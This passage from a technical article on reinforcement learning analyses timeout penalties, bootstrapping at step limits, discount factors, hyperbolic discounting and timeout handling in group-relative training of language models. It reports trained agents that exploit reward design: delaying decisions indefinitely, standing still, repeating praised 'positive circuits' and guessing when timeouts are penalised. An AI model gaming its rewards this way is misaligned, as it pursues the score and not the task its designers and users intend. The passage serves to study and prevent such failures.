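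For committing at once to beat never committing, the penalty in this example has to exceed 1/γ^(T−1). The table gives the minimum size.

| Step limit, T | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 175 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 34,000 | 2.70 | 1.10 |
| 500 | 6.8 × 10²² | 151 | 1.65 |

At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a common combination in benchmark tasks, the penalty would have to exceed about 22,900. For other rewards, the condition is

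**penalty > [c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) − R] / γ^(T−1)**

With R = 1, c = 0.02, γ = 0.99 and T = 500, this gives about 149.

A penalty of the right size makes committing at once better than never committing, but an agent can also commit after a delay, which may return more than either. With R = −1, K = −10, γ = 0.99 and T = 231, committing at once returns −1 and never committing returns about −0.99. An agent that commits with probability 0.02 at each step returns about −0.68. Without a step limit, it would delay the loss by 49 steps on average, and fewer than 1% of its episodes reach the limit of 231. An agent that can observe the current step does better still by waiting until the last step to commit, for a return of −0.10.

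A timeout penalty can therefore prevent timeouts while the agent still delays. In this example, the agent decides promptly only if each switch carries a penalty. By the one-step test, any per-step penalty above (1 − γ) × 1 = 0.01 makes committing at once the best plan, even without a large penalty at the end.

These thresholds compare returns, and a trained agent may respond to a much smaller penalty. As the previous section showed, an agent that learns by one-step bootstrapping, has no clock and counts the cut-off as the end stores a single value for all of its steps. If it always switches and c = 0, that value settles at

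v = K/(T(1 − γ) + γ)

At T = 500 and γ = 0.99, this is K/5.99, so a penalty of just over 6 is enough to make looping look worse than a loss of 1. If the agent estimated the return from the start of the episode correctly, it would need a penalty of 151. The smaller penalty works only because the agent can't tell the first step from the last, so adding a clock or changing the algorithm could make it loop again.

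The environment may also add K while the algorithm bootstraps at the cut-off, which makes the target on the last step c + K + γ·v(s′). For the same agent without a clock, a negative K then affects the learned value in the same way as lowering every step's reward by |K|/T. With c = 0.02, a penalty of 1 cancels the whole per-step reward at T = 50 and half of it at T = 100. A designer who wants this effect can lower c directly, so that the effect does not depend on the step limit.

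### A penalty that depends on the episode

A fixed K can leave some timed-out episodes with a higher return than some successful ones. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024) avoided this with a penalty that depends on how many simulator calls the agent has already made. They trained an agent to help find good settings, such as the position of an antenna in a room, for simulators that take a lot of compute. At each step, the agent could run the simulator for a reward of −1, or use an approximation that takes little compute for a reward of 0. An episode ended in success when the settings reached a target quality, and in failure after T = 1,000 steps or L simulator calls (L was 30 in a particle physics task and 50 in the others).

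Without a further penalty, the agent could earn the highest possible return, 0, by never running the simulator, even if it never reached the target. Unlike in a delay loop, the approximation still moves the settings at each step, but the incentive is similar because the agent loses nothing by letting the episode run out.

If the agent has made l simulator calls when it runs out of steps, it receives a penalty of

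**−(L − l) − 1**

An agent that times out after l calls has already received −l for them, so a final penalty of −(L − l) − 1 brings its total to −L − 1. If it runs out of calls instead, then l = L, so the penalty is −1 and the total is the same. A successful episode uses at most L calls, so its total is at least −L, and every failure therefore scores at least 1 less than every success. With L = 50, an agent that times out after 3 calls receives −48 on top of its −3, for a total of −51, while a success that takes all 50 calls scores −50.

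This argument assumes that rewards are not discounted. Bakker and colleagues trained with γ = 1, so the guarantee holds in their experiments, but it would fail at γ = 0.99. An agent that never ran the simulator would receive −51 at step 1,000, which discounting would shrink to about −0.002. A success that used a single call on the first step would score −1, far worse than the timeout. The penalty would have to be about 1.2 million to equal 51 after discounting. Even at γ = 0.999, the penalty of 51 would shrink to 18.8, so a success that made 20 calls at the start would score worse than a timeout with none.

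The agent's input included the number of steps taken and the number of calls made, so the agent had the information to predict the penalty. Bakker and colleagues also observed that training was more stable when the penalty depended on the number of calls rather than the number of steps.

### What penalties did in a crowd simulation

*Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) compares results with and without a penalty. The simulated pedestrians had to walk to a goal through a crowd, and their main reward was the negative of the energy they used. A typical person walking at v metres per second uses 2.23 + 1.26v² joules per second for each kilogram of body mass. Standing still therefore uses 2.23 joules per kilogram every second, and walking at the most efficient speed uses about 3.35 joules per kilogram for every metre.

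Episodes lasted at most 200 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 20 seconds. Standing still for that long incurs an energy penalty of 44.6, the same as walking 13.3 metres. If the goal is further away, an agent rewarded only for saving energy does better by standing still until the timeout, even without discounting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues show that the limit has to be more than twice the walking time to rule this out. Discounting adds to the problem because walking uses extra energy immediately, while finishing early saves energy only later.

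They tried two penalties for agents that had not reached the goal by the limit. One was the energy needed to walk the remaining distance at the most efficient speed. The other was the energy needed at the agent's own average speed towards the goal so far. This average speed needed a floor of 0.1 metres per second. Without it, an agent that had hardly moved would have received a penalty large enough to destabilise training, and an agent that had moved away from its goal would have received a bonus.

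To test the penalties, agents first learned to walk to their goals with a different reward, then switched to a reward based on energy, without any bonus for progress. The agents started on a circle and had to cross to the other side.

| Penalty after the switch | Discount factor, γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | Agents soon stood still for the whole episode |
| Based on the most efficient speed | 0.99 | Agents approached the goal slowly and exploited the lenient penalty |
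| Based on the agent's own average speed | 0.99 | Agents kept some of their skill, but succeeded significantly less often than with a bonus for progress |
| None | 1 | Agents performed as well as with a bonus for progress |

A one-time reward for reaching the goal did not stop agents from standing still at γ = 0.99. With that discount factor, the last of 200 steps has a weight of only 0.135, so an agent at the start of an episode has little reason to avoid even a fairly large penalty then. These agents had already learned to walk to the goal, so a failure to find it doesn't explain why they stood still.

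The timeout penalty mattered most when nothing else gave the agents a reason to finish. When they also received a bonus for progress, the penalty had no consistent effect. Adding a penalty based on average speed improved the energy score (lower is better) from 114.8 to 95.0 in a scenario with a narrow opening, but worsened it from 63.3 to 77.6 in a corridor.

### Evidence for bootstrapping

Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping on tasks in which the agent was supposed to keep going after the training limit. In their gridworld with goals worth 50 and 20, the agent still trained in three-step episodes but now bootstrapped at each cut-off. Before, it had learned to head for the closest goal. With bootstrapping, it learned to head for the larger goal from every cell, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

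They then trained PPO agents on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking robots, in episodes of 300 steps, and tested them in episodes of up to a million steps. The agents that bootstrapped did significantly better than the ordinary ones, including those trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. On Hopper, an agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

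In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a target, which then moved to a new place. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The task had no terminal state, so every training episode was cut off. Again, the agent that bootstrapped did far better.

Bootstrapping also helped agents that learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the program samples repeatedly. Old records of cut-offs become misleading as the agent's policy changes. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, larger buffers made an ordinary agent learn much more slowly. With bootstrapping, the agent learned faster and buffer size made almost no difference, on average over 30 runs.

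In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found a similar benefit with TD3, an algorithm that uses a replay buffer. They trained simulated robots in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with ten runs per setting. Bootstrapping at the limit improved the results significantly, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reached the limit more easily than the other robots.

In the largest study of the question, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) found no such benefit. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare over 50 design choices. How they handled episodes cut off by the step limit had no visible effect on performance, and they concluded that large step limits need no special handling.

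Several differences between the experiments may explain the disagreement. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the reason is the length of the limit, which was 1,000 steps in all five tasks. The switch-or-commit example supports this explanation. At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, always switching is worth 1.9999 from the start of the episode if rewards after the cut-off are counted as zero, and 2 with bootstrapping. At T = 50, the values are 0.79 and 2.

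The treatments also differed. When Andrychowicz and colleagues treated abandoned episodes specially, they set the target for the last state to its current estimated value, so the last step taught the agent nothing directly. Pardo and colleagues set the target to the last reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The tests differed too. A test of a million steps will reveal that a policy works only up to the training limit, but a score based on ordinary episodes may not.

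But a long limit can't be the whole explanation, since Reda and colleagues saw gains at 1,000 steps. They used a different type of algorithm, which trains repeatedly on stored cut-offs. In any case, the null result is not a reliable guide for experiments on delay loops, because a looping agent reaches the limit in every episode and experiments with simple decisions tend to use limits much shorter than 1,000 steps.

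In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) wanted SAC, another algorithm with a replay buffer, to match PPO at training legged robots in thousands of parallel simulations. They corrected the targets for timeouts, narrowed the range of actions, made early exploration more cautious and used rewards from several steps in each target. With all of these changes, SAC matched or beat PPO on seven robots. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting for timeouts.

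### Getting the bootstrapped value right

Bootstrapping requires the state in which the episode stopped, but many simulators reset automatically after a cut-off and return the first state of the next episode. If the program bootstraps from that state, it assigns a robot that was about to fall at the limit the value of a robot standing safely at the start. Sabatini and colleagues changed their simulator's interface to also return the state before the reset.

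They stored that state in the replay buffer rather than its estimated value. The program may reuse a stored step many times while the agent's estimates and policy change, so a value calculated at the time of the step would go out of date. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so it can calculate the value once.

For the same reason, the program should bootstrap only if `terminated` is false, as it does when adding K. If an agent commits on the last step, code that checks only `truncated` would add the value of a future that doesn't exist. In the example with R = 1 and a looping value of 2, the target for committing on that step would be 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98 instead of 1.

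Some algorithms collect a fixed number of steps before each update, so a batch may end in the middle of an episode that continues in the next batch. This third kind of boundary can be confused with termination and truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for the calculations involved, uses a value of zero after a termination and an estimated value after a truncation. It also uses an estimate at the edge of a batch, but doesn't treat the edge as the end of an episode.

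Even with correct code, bootstrapping depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. Pardo and colleagues note that an agent may never reach some states if every episode is short and starts in the same place, and recommend varying the starting states widely. The discount factor also has to be below 1 if the loop gives a positive reward. With c = 0.02 and γ = 1, the target for another switch is always 0.02 more than the current estimate, so the estimate grows without limit. The step limit would keep the return finite if rewards after the cut-off were counted as zero, but bootstrapping removes that bound by adding an estimate of those rewards.

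A designer who doesn't trust the estimates can let the episode run on. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, did this when they prepared an agent's value estimates before the main training. They extended episodes past the nominal limit T until any remaining rewards would be too heavily discounted to matter. If no reward is larger than r_max in size and the designer accepts an error of at most τ, the extended limit is

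**T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max)/ln γ**

rounded up to a whole step. In the switch-or-commit example, an agent that always switches receives 0.02 per step, so its loop is worth 2 at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.999. Measuring that value to within 1% takes 459 extra steps at γ = 0.99 (where τ = 0.02) and 4,603 at γ = 0.999 (where τ = 0.2). The program uses the extra steps only to calculate the returns for the first T. This avoids relying on an estimate, but it is expensive when γ is high, and it works only if the simulation can continue past the limit.

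### Matching the treatment to the task

If the limit is one of the task's own rules, nothing after it counts, and the program should treat the cut-off as the end of the episode. K should then reflect the real consequence of running out of time, if there is one. *CogReact* (2023), a model of how long people take to answer maths problems, has such a limit. The people in its dataset had at most 10 seconds per problem, so the agent has 50 steps of 0.2 seconds each, with a penalty of −1 if it exceeds them.

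Bootstrapping would be a mistake in such a task. Suppose T = 50 is a real deadline in the example with R = 1 and c = 0.02. An agent that bootstraps at the cut-off assigns looping a value of 2, so it loops and collects 0.79 instead of the 1 it could have had by committing at once. If the race really ends after the last lap, the racing driver described by Towers and colleagues makes the same kind of error by slowing down for a corner it will never reach.

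If the limit exists only to make training practical, bootstrapping is the right treatment. The limit then no longer affects which policy is best, so the designer can choose it for convenience, although it can still affect what the agent learns. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes both points about tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal as fast as possible. In these tasks, the limit affected how often an untrained agent happened to reach the goal in its first 20,000 steps, and agents that reached it more often at that stage performed better at the end of training.

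Many experiments with two options fall between these cases, because the designer picked the limit for convenience but still wants a decision before it. A penalty for timing out makes the limit a real deadline. A designer who adds one should show the agent how much time is left, account for discounting when choosing the size of the penalty, and expect some agents to decide as late as they can.

Bootstrapping is usually the better choice if the agent should also decide promptly. Whether it should commit then depends only on c, R and γ, not on the step limit. The designer still has to keep c below (1 − γ)R, which means penalizing every switch if deciding brings an expected loss.

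## Choosing the discount factor

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the value of a steady stream of rewards but doesn't change the value of an immediate decision. In the switch-or-commit example with R = 1 and c = 0.02, the best policy therefore changes from committing at once to never committing as γ rises past 0.98.

A low γ can also make an agent postpone committing. Suppose that committing gives R = −1 and each switch gives −0.02. Switching forever is then worth −0.4 at γ = 0.95 and −2 at γ = 0.99, so the agent should keep switching at 0.95 and commit at 0.99. Lowering γ would fix the first task but cause endless switching in this one. A lower γ also shrinks any penalty for timing out.

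Dewanto and Gallagher describe a critical value, the Blackwell discount factor, above which raising the discount factor further no longer changes the best policy in a finite problem. An agent with a discount factor below this value may learn a policy that is poor in the long run, while one with a discount factor far above it learns more slowly, because errors and the amount of experience needed grow with 1/(1 − γ). In one of their gridworlds the critical value was about 0.83. The Blackwell discount factor is only a partial guide, because it is hard to calculate even for someone who knows all the rules of a task, and it varies between tasks of the same family.

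Choosing a γ above the critical value helps only if the rewards match what the designer wants. With R = 1 and c = 0.02, the critical value is 0.98, and the delay loop is the best policy for every γ between 0.98 and 1.

### How long to gather information

The discount factor also sets how long an agent should study a question before it answers. Suppose that each look at the evidence takes one step and earns nothing, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. After n looks, the agent's accuracy is

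**1 − 0.5 × 0.8^n**

It is right 50% of the time without looking, 60% after one look and 68% after two. Answering after n looks returns γ^n times the accuracy. At γ = 0.9, the returns for zero to three looks are 0.5, 0.54, 0.551 and 0.542, so two looks are best. At γ = 0.99, the best number is 11, which gives an accuracy of 96%. In general, another look pays as long as

**0.8^n > 2(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.8γ)**

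If γ is below about 0.83, the agent should guess immediately. At γ = 1, the right-hand side is 0 and another look always helps. The gains shrink quickly (the twelfth look adds 0.9 percentage points and the thirty-first about 0.01) but never reach zero, so there is no best stopping point. An agent that keeps looking as long as another look helps will never answer and will earn nothing.

Small changes to the rewards change these numbers a lot. The table gives the best number of looks in the basic task and in two variants, one with an unintended bonus of 0.02 per look and one in which a wrong answer earns −3.

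| γ | Basic task | Bonus of 0.02 per look | Wrong answer earns −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.98 | 8 | Never answers | 14 |
| 0.99 | 11 | Never answers | 17 |
| 0.999 | 21 | Never answers | 27 |
| 1 | No best number | Never answers | No best number |

The bonus hardly matters at γ = 0.9, but from γ = 0.98 upwards it stops the agent from ever answering. The penalty for mistakes has a large effect even at γ = 0.5, where the agent looks four times before answering. This raises its accuracy to 80%, just above the 75% it needs to break even on average. Below 75%, the agent expects a loss from answering, and discounting also makes that loss smaller with each delay.

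A penalty per look can replace discounting in the basic task. With γ = 1 and a penalty of 0.01 per look, the best number is again 11. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) treats the two methods as equivalent for tasks whose only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The methods differ when the agent expects a loss, because discounting then favours waiting, while a penalty per look still favours answering.

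Ayoub and colleagues also prove that in such tasks, an agent with γ close enough to 1 prefers the policies with the highest success rate and, among those, the ones that succeed in the fewest steps. The result assumes that the episode has a fixed maximum length and that the agent chooses among a finite set of policies. With a lower γ, the agent may prefer a quick guess. In a version of their example, one policy always succeeds, in three or four steps with equal probability, and another takes two steps but succeeds only 90% of the time. The reliable policy has the higher return only if γ is above 0.93.

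They conclude that, up to a point, an agent can give shorter answers without losing accuracy, and their experiments with language models on maths problems support this. It is possible only if some of the steps are unnecessary. In the information-gathering example, every look adds a little accuracy, so taking fewer looks always reduces it. With a limit of 50 steps, the most accurate policy takes 49 looks, and it is optimal under discounting only if γ is above about 0.999998.

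### A sweep of γ in language agents

Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, measured a similar lengthening in trained agents. Their language models carried out household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), shopped on a simulated website (WebShop) and operated Android phones and desktop computers. The agents could try an action, note what they found and go back before continuing with the task. These are the average numbers of steps per episode after training with different values of γ:

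| γ | ALFWorld | WebShop | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | 17.3 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.95 | 31.8 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| 1.0 | 43.9 | 38.7 | 44.8 | 42.6 |

Episodes roughly doubled in length between γ = 0.9 and γ = 1. In the information-gathering example the increase is far larger, from two looks at γ = 0.9 to no limit at γ = 1. The two increases are not directly comparable, because the experiment with episodes uses γ differently, to calculate an exploration reward. At each step, the program scores how useful the agent's existing notes are for completing the task, and how useful they would be with the newly seen state added. The exploration reward is the larger of the first score and γ² times the second. The exponent is 2 because the agent needs one step to see something new and another to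 use it.

Exploring therefore raises this reward only if the new information multiplies the score by more than 1/γ². That threshold is 4 at γ = 0.5, 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and 1.11 at γ = 0.95, and at γ = 1 any improvement is enough. The rewards for completing the task and for using the right output format do not depend on γ in this way. Hua and colleagues also use γ for ordinary discounting when they define the general problem, but their sweep mainly tests how generously to reward exploration.

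They describe γ's effect on success qualitatively. A low γ removes most of the reward for exploring, so training becomes much like ordinary training for the goal. A very high γ can make agents collect redundant or noisy information that interferes with their decisions. They chose 0.9 as the best compromise between success and episode length. With γ at 0.9, their largest model completed 76% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 46% for a model of the same size trained by a standard method. However, the methods differ in much more than γ.

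The trend is more reliable than the individual step counts. For this method, a second comparison in the same paper lists 58.5 steps on ALFWorld and 33.2 on WebShop, while the first lists 22.5 and 19.8. The figures for the other two environments match. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Human trainers and positive circuits

In some experiments a person supplies the rewards, by pressing one key to praise the agent and another to punish it. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that people who do this give mostly praise. Of 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

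When a trainer gives a lot of praise, an agent can usually find a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. Even with discounting at γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50, which may be more than the trainer can give for reaching the goal.

In their first experiment, the researchers modelled the rewards that each of 19 people had given in Mountain Car, then trained new agents on each model with different values of γ. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. At γ = 1, the car never reached the goal in the final 500 episodes under any of the 19 models, which was the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, the same happened under 18 of them. The agents at γ = 1 had collected more predicted praise than those at γ = 0, and all five that the researchers watched were repeating a circuit.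 Many had performed well early in training, so a shorter run could have missed the failure.

The people in that experiment had trained agents with γ = 0, and might have given different rewards to an agent with a higher γ. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which each person trained an agent live, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The task was a maze of 30 cells with a shortest route of 19 moves. Training stopped after the agent reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. After exclusions, each setting had 7 to 10 trainers.

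Success fell steadily as γ rose. Significantly more agents reached the goal five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 0.9. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very clear, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant. All the trainers gave mostly praise at γ = 0, while most gave mostly punishment at γ = 0.99 and above. At each setting, the agents that never reached the goal had the highest ratios of praise to punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the agent barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

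Of the 42 reward models from this experiment, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Half of the people who gave mostly punishment also created one, so a negative average reward doesn't rule out a rewarding loop. Making every reward negative would remove the circuits, but Knox and Stone rejected this because trainers could no longer mark some endings as bad.

### Letting the task continue after the goal

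Knox and Stone then changed what happened at the goal. In the episodic version, reaching it ended the episode, so the agent could receive no further praise. In the continuing version, the agent went back to the start and counted later rewards as part of the same run, so reaching the goal no longer meant giving up future praise.

With 20 to 23 trainers per setting, success was now similar at every γ below 1 and lower at γ = 1. The share of agents that reached the goal five times was highest at γ = 0.99. Among the fully successful trainers, the balance of praise and punishment no longer varied across values of γ below 1.

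High discount factors also had an advantage in this version. Knox and Stone started the successful agents from each of ten cells that were not on the best route, and 18 of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the best route, 9 of those 19 found another way. Only one of the 14 agents trained at γ = 0.9 did so, and none trained at lower values did. The agents trained at γ = 0.99 had learned something about where the goal was, while the others had mostly learned which moves the trainer liked.

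These results depended on an algorithm that updated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, which is impractical in large tasks. A second algorithm concentrated its updates on cells near the agent. In the continuing maze, agents using it took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the first algorithm. Praise raised the values of familiar cells while distant ones stayed at zero, so the agents kept returning to the familiar cells. With the second algorithm, the continuing version was not significantly better than the episodic one.

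A final experiment at γ = 0.99 added a pit that the agent was supposed to avoid. The thorough algorithm again did far better in the continuing version than in the episodic one. In the episodic version, the algorithm with local updates produced more agents that fully succeeded than the thorough one did. Knox and Stone suspect that the algorithm with local updates was worse at finding the positive circuits. A fault in the rewards may thus go unnoticed until a better optimiser is used.

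In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reported only the episodic results and suspected that γ = 0 would generally be best for common episodic tasks. They later recommended using a low γ or letting the agent experience the task as continuing. They favour a low γ for present applications because local updates are hard to avoid there. The samples were small and the main task was a simple maze, so the exact success rates may not carry over, but the same pattern appeared with two tasks and several groups of trainers.

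### Hyperbolic discounting

In all of these experiments, one step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor whether the reward is near or far away. This is geometric discounting. Hyperbolic discounting, which some researchers use to model human impatience, instead gives a reward d steps away the weight

**1/(1 + κd)**

where κ sets how steeply the weight falls. With κ = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Moving a reward from now to the next step halves it, but moving it from step 10 to step 11 reduces it by only 8%.

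Suppose that committing costs 1 immediately and brings a reward of 5 two steps later, and that switching earns nothing. With κ = 1, the agent values its plans as follows:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Commit now | −1 + 5/3 = 0.67 |
| Commit after 1 switch | −1/2 + 5/4 = 0.75 |
| Commit after 2 switches | −1/3 + 5/5 = 0.67 |
| Never commit | 0 |

The best plan is to switch once and then commit. After the switch, the agent is in the same position as before, so it makes the same plan again. It always intends to commit at the next step and never does, although committing at any step would be better. A geometric discounter can't get stuck this way, because waiting one step multiplies the value of committing by γ. If committing has positive value, committing now is therefore better than committing later.

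Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) produced this behaviour in software in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. They gave their agent the rules of its environment, and it planned by searching through possible courses of action. At each step it could either take a reward of 4 or choose the other action, which earned 1,000 when taken for six consecutive steps. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, while always working for the large one earned 33,000.

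Under geometric discounting, the agent always took the small reward at γ = 0.4 and below, and always worked for the large one at γ = 0.6 and above. At γ = 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, probably because their values were so close that small errors in the search determined its choice. Its actions always agreed with its previous plan.

Under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once and then start on the large one. It took the small reward all 200 times. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination.

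The experiment shows the pattern, but its value of κ needs checking. Under the paper's formula, a reward of 1,000 received five steps later is worth 100 at κ = 1.8, so the agent should have started at once. The paper also reports that the agent became more patient when κ rose above 1.8, but a larger κ should make it less patient under the formula. The code may have used a different formula or scale.

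Lamont and colleagues also tested power discounting, in which the weights depend on how long the agent has been running, so that the agent grows more patient with age. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated for a while, and finally always worked for the large reward. None of its actions contradicted its previous plan, so a change in behaviour over time is not in itself a sign of procrastination. Their test for procrastination is to record the agent's plan at each step and compare it with the next action. An agent in an ordinary rewarded loop plans to keep looping, but one that procrastinates because of hyperbolic discounting plans to stop.

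### Average reward as an alternative

A designer can avoid γ by having the agent maximise its average reward per step over an endless run. Dewanto and Gallagher explain how to apply this to a task with episodes. Each episode's end leads to a reset state, and one step with a reward of 0 starts the next episode. Time spent on one decision then delays all later ones.

In the switch-or-commit example, an agent that makes t switches before each commitment now averages

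**(c·t + R)/(t + 2)**

With R = 1 and c = 0.02, committing at once averages a reward of 0.5 per step and switching forever averages 0.02. Switching forever is better only if c exceeds R/2, whereas in separate episodes at γ = 0.99, any c above 0.01 would be enough. Most of this improvement comes from counting rewards after restarts, since with γ still at 0.99 but the rewards of later episodes included, c would have to exceed 0.503. This also helps to explain why Knox and Stone's continuing task worked at high γ.

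Maximizing average reward gives the agent a stronger incentive to postpone a loss. If R = −1, committing at once averages −0.5 per step, because each commitment leads to another loss. The designer would need a penalty of more than 0.5 per switch to make the agent commit, compared with just over 0.01 in separate episodes at γ = 0.99.

Maximizing average reward per step can also make the agent careless. In the information-gathering example, guessing at once earns an average of 0.5/2 = 0.25 per step, while looking once first earns 0.6/3 = 0.2. The agent should therefore guess at once, because a new question always follows. This is sensible if questions are unlimited and time is scarce, but not if each question matters. If 50 idle steps separated the questions, the best number of looks would be nine.

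Average reward also depends on how the designer models the end of an episode. If a finished episode leads to a state that earns 0 forever, every policy that finishes has an average of 0, and a loop with any positive c has a higher average. Dewanto and Gallagher's conversion to restarts assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode, but a delay loop doesn't unless the step limit also triggers a reset. Anything that happens only once also has no effect on the average. An agent that delays for 1,000 steps before its first decision and decides promptly from then on has the same average as one that never delays.

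### Choosing and reporting a range

Before training, the designer can calculate the values of γ at which the best behaviour changes. For a loop with a steady positive reward, γ has to stay below 1 − c/R. If information matters, γ also has to be high enough for the agent to collect it. In the information-gathering example, the agent needs eight looks to reach at least 90% accuracy, which requires a γ of about 0.98 without a bonus for looking. With the bonus of 0.02 per look, the agent never answers at that value, but at γ = 0.97 it looks 11 times and then answers.

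The values to test should be spaced by their horizon, 1/(1 − γ), rather than by γ itself. Horizons of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps correspond to γ = 0.9, 0.967, 0.99, 0.997 and 0.999. An evenly spaced sweep of γ from 0.5 to 1 would put most of its points where the horizon changes little. It helps to add a value on each side of any calculated threshold, but not at the threshold itself, where two policies have nearly equal returns and results can be erratic, as they were for Lamont and colleagues at γ = 0.5. Good results at a few values don't guarantee good results at the values between them. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a policy can be best in two separate ranges of γ but not in the range between.

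Papers that report γ should also report the length of a step. Knox and Stone describe a system with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds, in which a reward one second ahead had a weight of only 0.134, so the agent was very short-sighted in real time. A designer who halves the step length must replace γ with its square root to keep the same horizon in seconds, so 0.99 becomes 0.995. Some papers omit γ entirely, and Knox and Stone had to ask other researchers for the values used in three publications. Papers should also state which rewards γ multiplies, as the sweep by Hua and colleagues shows.

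Discounted returns are not comparable across values of γ, because the same loop is worth 0.4 at γ = 0.95 and 2 at γ = 0.99. For each value, an experimenter should instead report the success rate, the share of episodes that end in a decision, the number of steps before the decision and the undiscounted reward. Training may also take longer at high values of γ, so learning curves help distinguish an agent that prefers to wait from one that has not finished learning. If only a narrow range of γ gives prompt and accurate decisions, correcting the rewards is safer than relying on that range, which will move whenever c or R changes.

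## Length and turn limits in training language models

A language model that solves a maths problem writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model that works as an agent calls tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, before it submits its work. In both cases, training cuts off an attempt that exceeds a set number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or turns (single replies from the model, often with a tool call), so the model must answer or submit before then.

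Most of these tasks give a reward only for the final result, so c = 0, and most of the training methods below don't discount, so γ = 1. Extra thinking then passes the one-step test only if it raises the chance of a correct answer.

Companies don't always publish how they set K, the timeout reward. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key training details in their reports on o1 and R1. The evidence in this section therefore comes from open recipes, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

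### Scoring attempts against a group

Many of these recipes use group-relative training, and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the standard version. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the program gives each one a score called the advantage:

**advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation**

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. GRPO doesn't estimate the values of states, so when an attempt is cut off, it can't bootstrap from the value of the last state.

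Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Two are correct and earn 1, three are wrong and earn 0, and three time out. The table shows how far the reward for each kind of attempt is from the group average. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change any signs.

| Treatment of timeouts | Group average | Correct | Wrong | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
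| Dropped from the group | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | No effect |
| Masked, but counted in the average | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | No effect |
| Scored −0.5 | 0.06 | +0.94 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| Scored −1 | −0.125 | +1.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

If timeouts score 0, training discourages them exactly as much as wrong answers. If the program drops them from training, answers with less than a 40% chance of being right are discouraged because their expected score is below average, but timeouts are not. This resembles the earlier case in which R is negative and the agent does better not to decide.

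A masked attempt has no direct effect on the model, although its reward may still count in the average. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a recipe for research agents, masks attempts that end without a proper answer but still counts their rewards in the average. In the example, the advantages of the five finished attempts would then add up to +0.75, compared with 0 if the program drops the timeouts, so some indirect pressure to finish remains.

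With a score of −1 for timeouts, a wrong answer given in time is 0.125 above average, so training reinforces guessing. In general, this happens whenever

**number of timeouts × size of penalty > number of correct answers**

With three timeouts and two correct answers, a timeout penalty above 2/3 reinforces wrong answers. If no attempt is correct, any penalty does so as long as some attempts time out. The same penalty can therefore encourage guessing early in training, when correct answers are rare, and stop doing so later.

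*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, gives a fixed reward of −0.5 to any run that doesn't reach its stopping point. A finished run receives a score from a grading rubric, minus 0.6 if its final response contains no reasoning. A finished run without reasoning would therefore receive a lower reward than an unfinished one if its rubric score were below 0.1.

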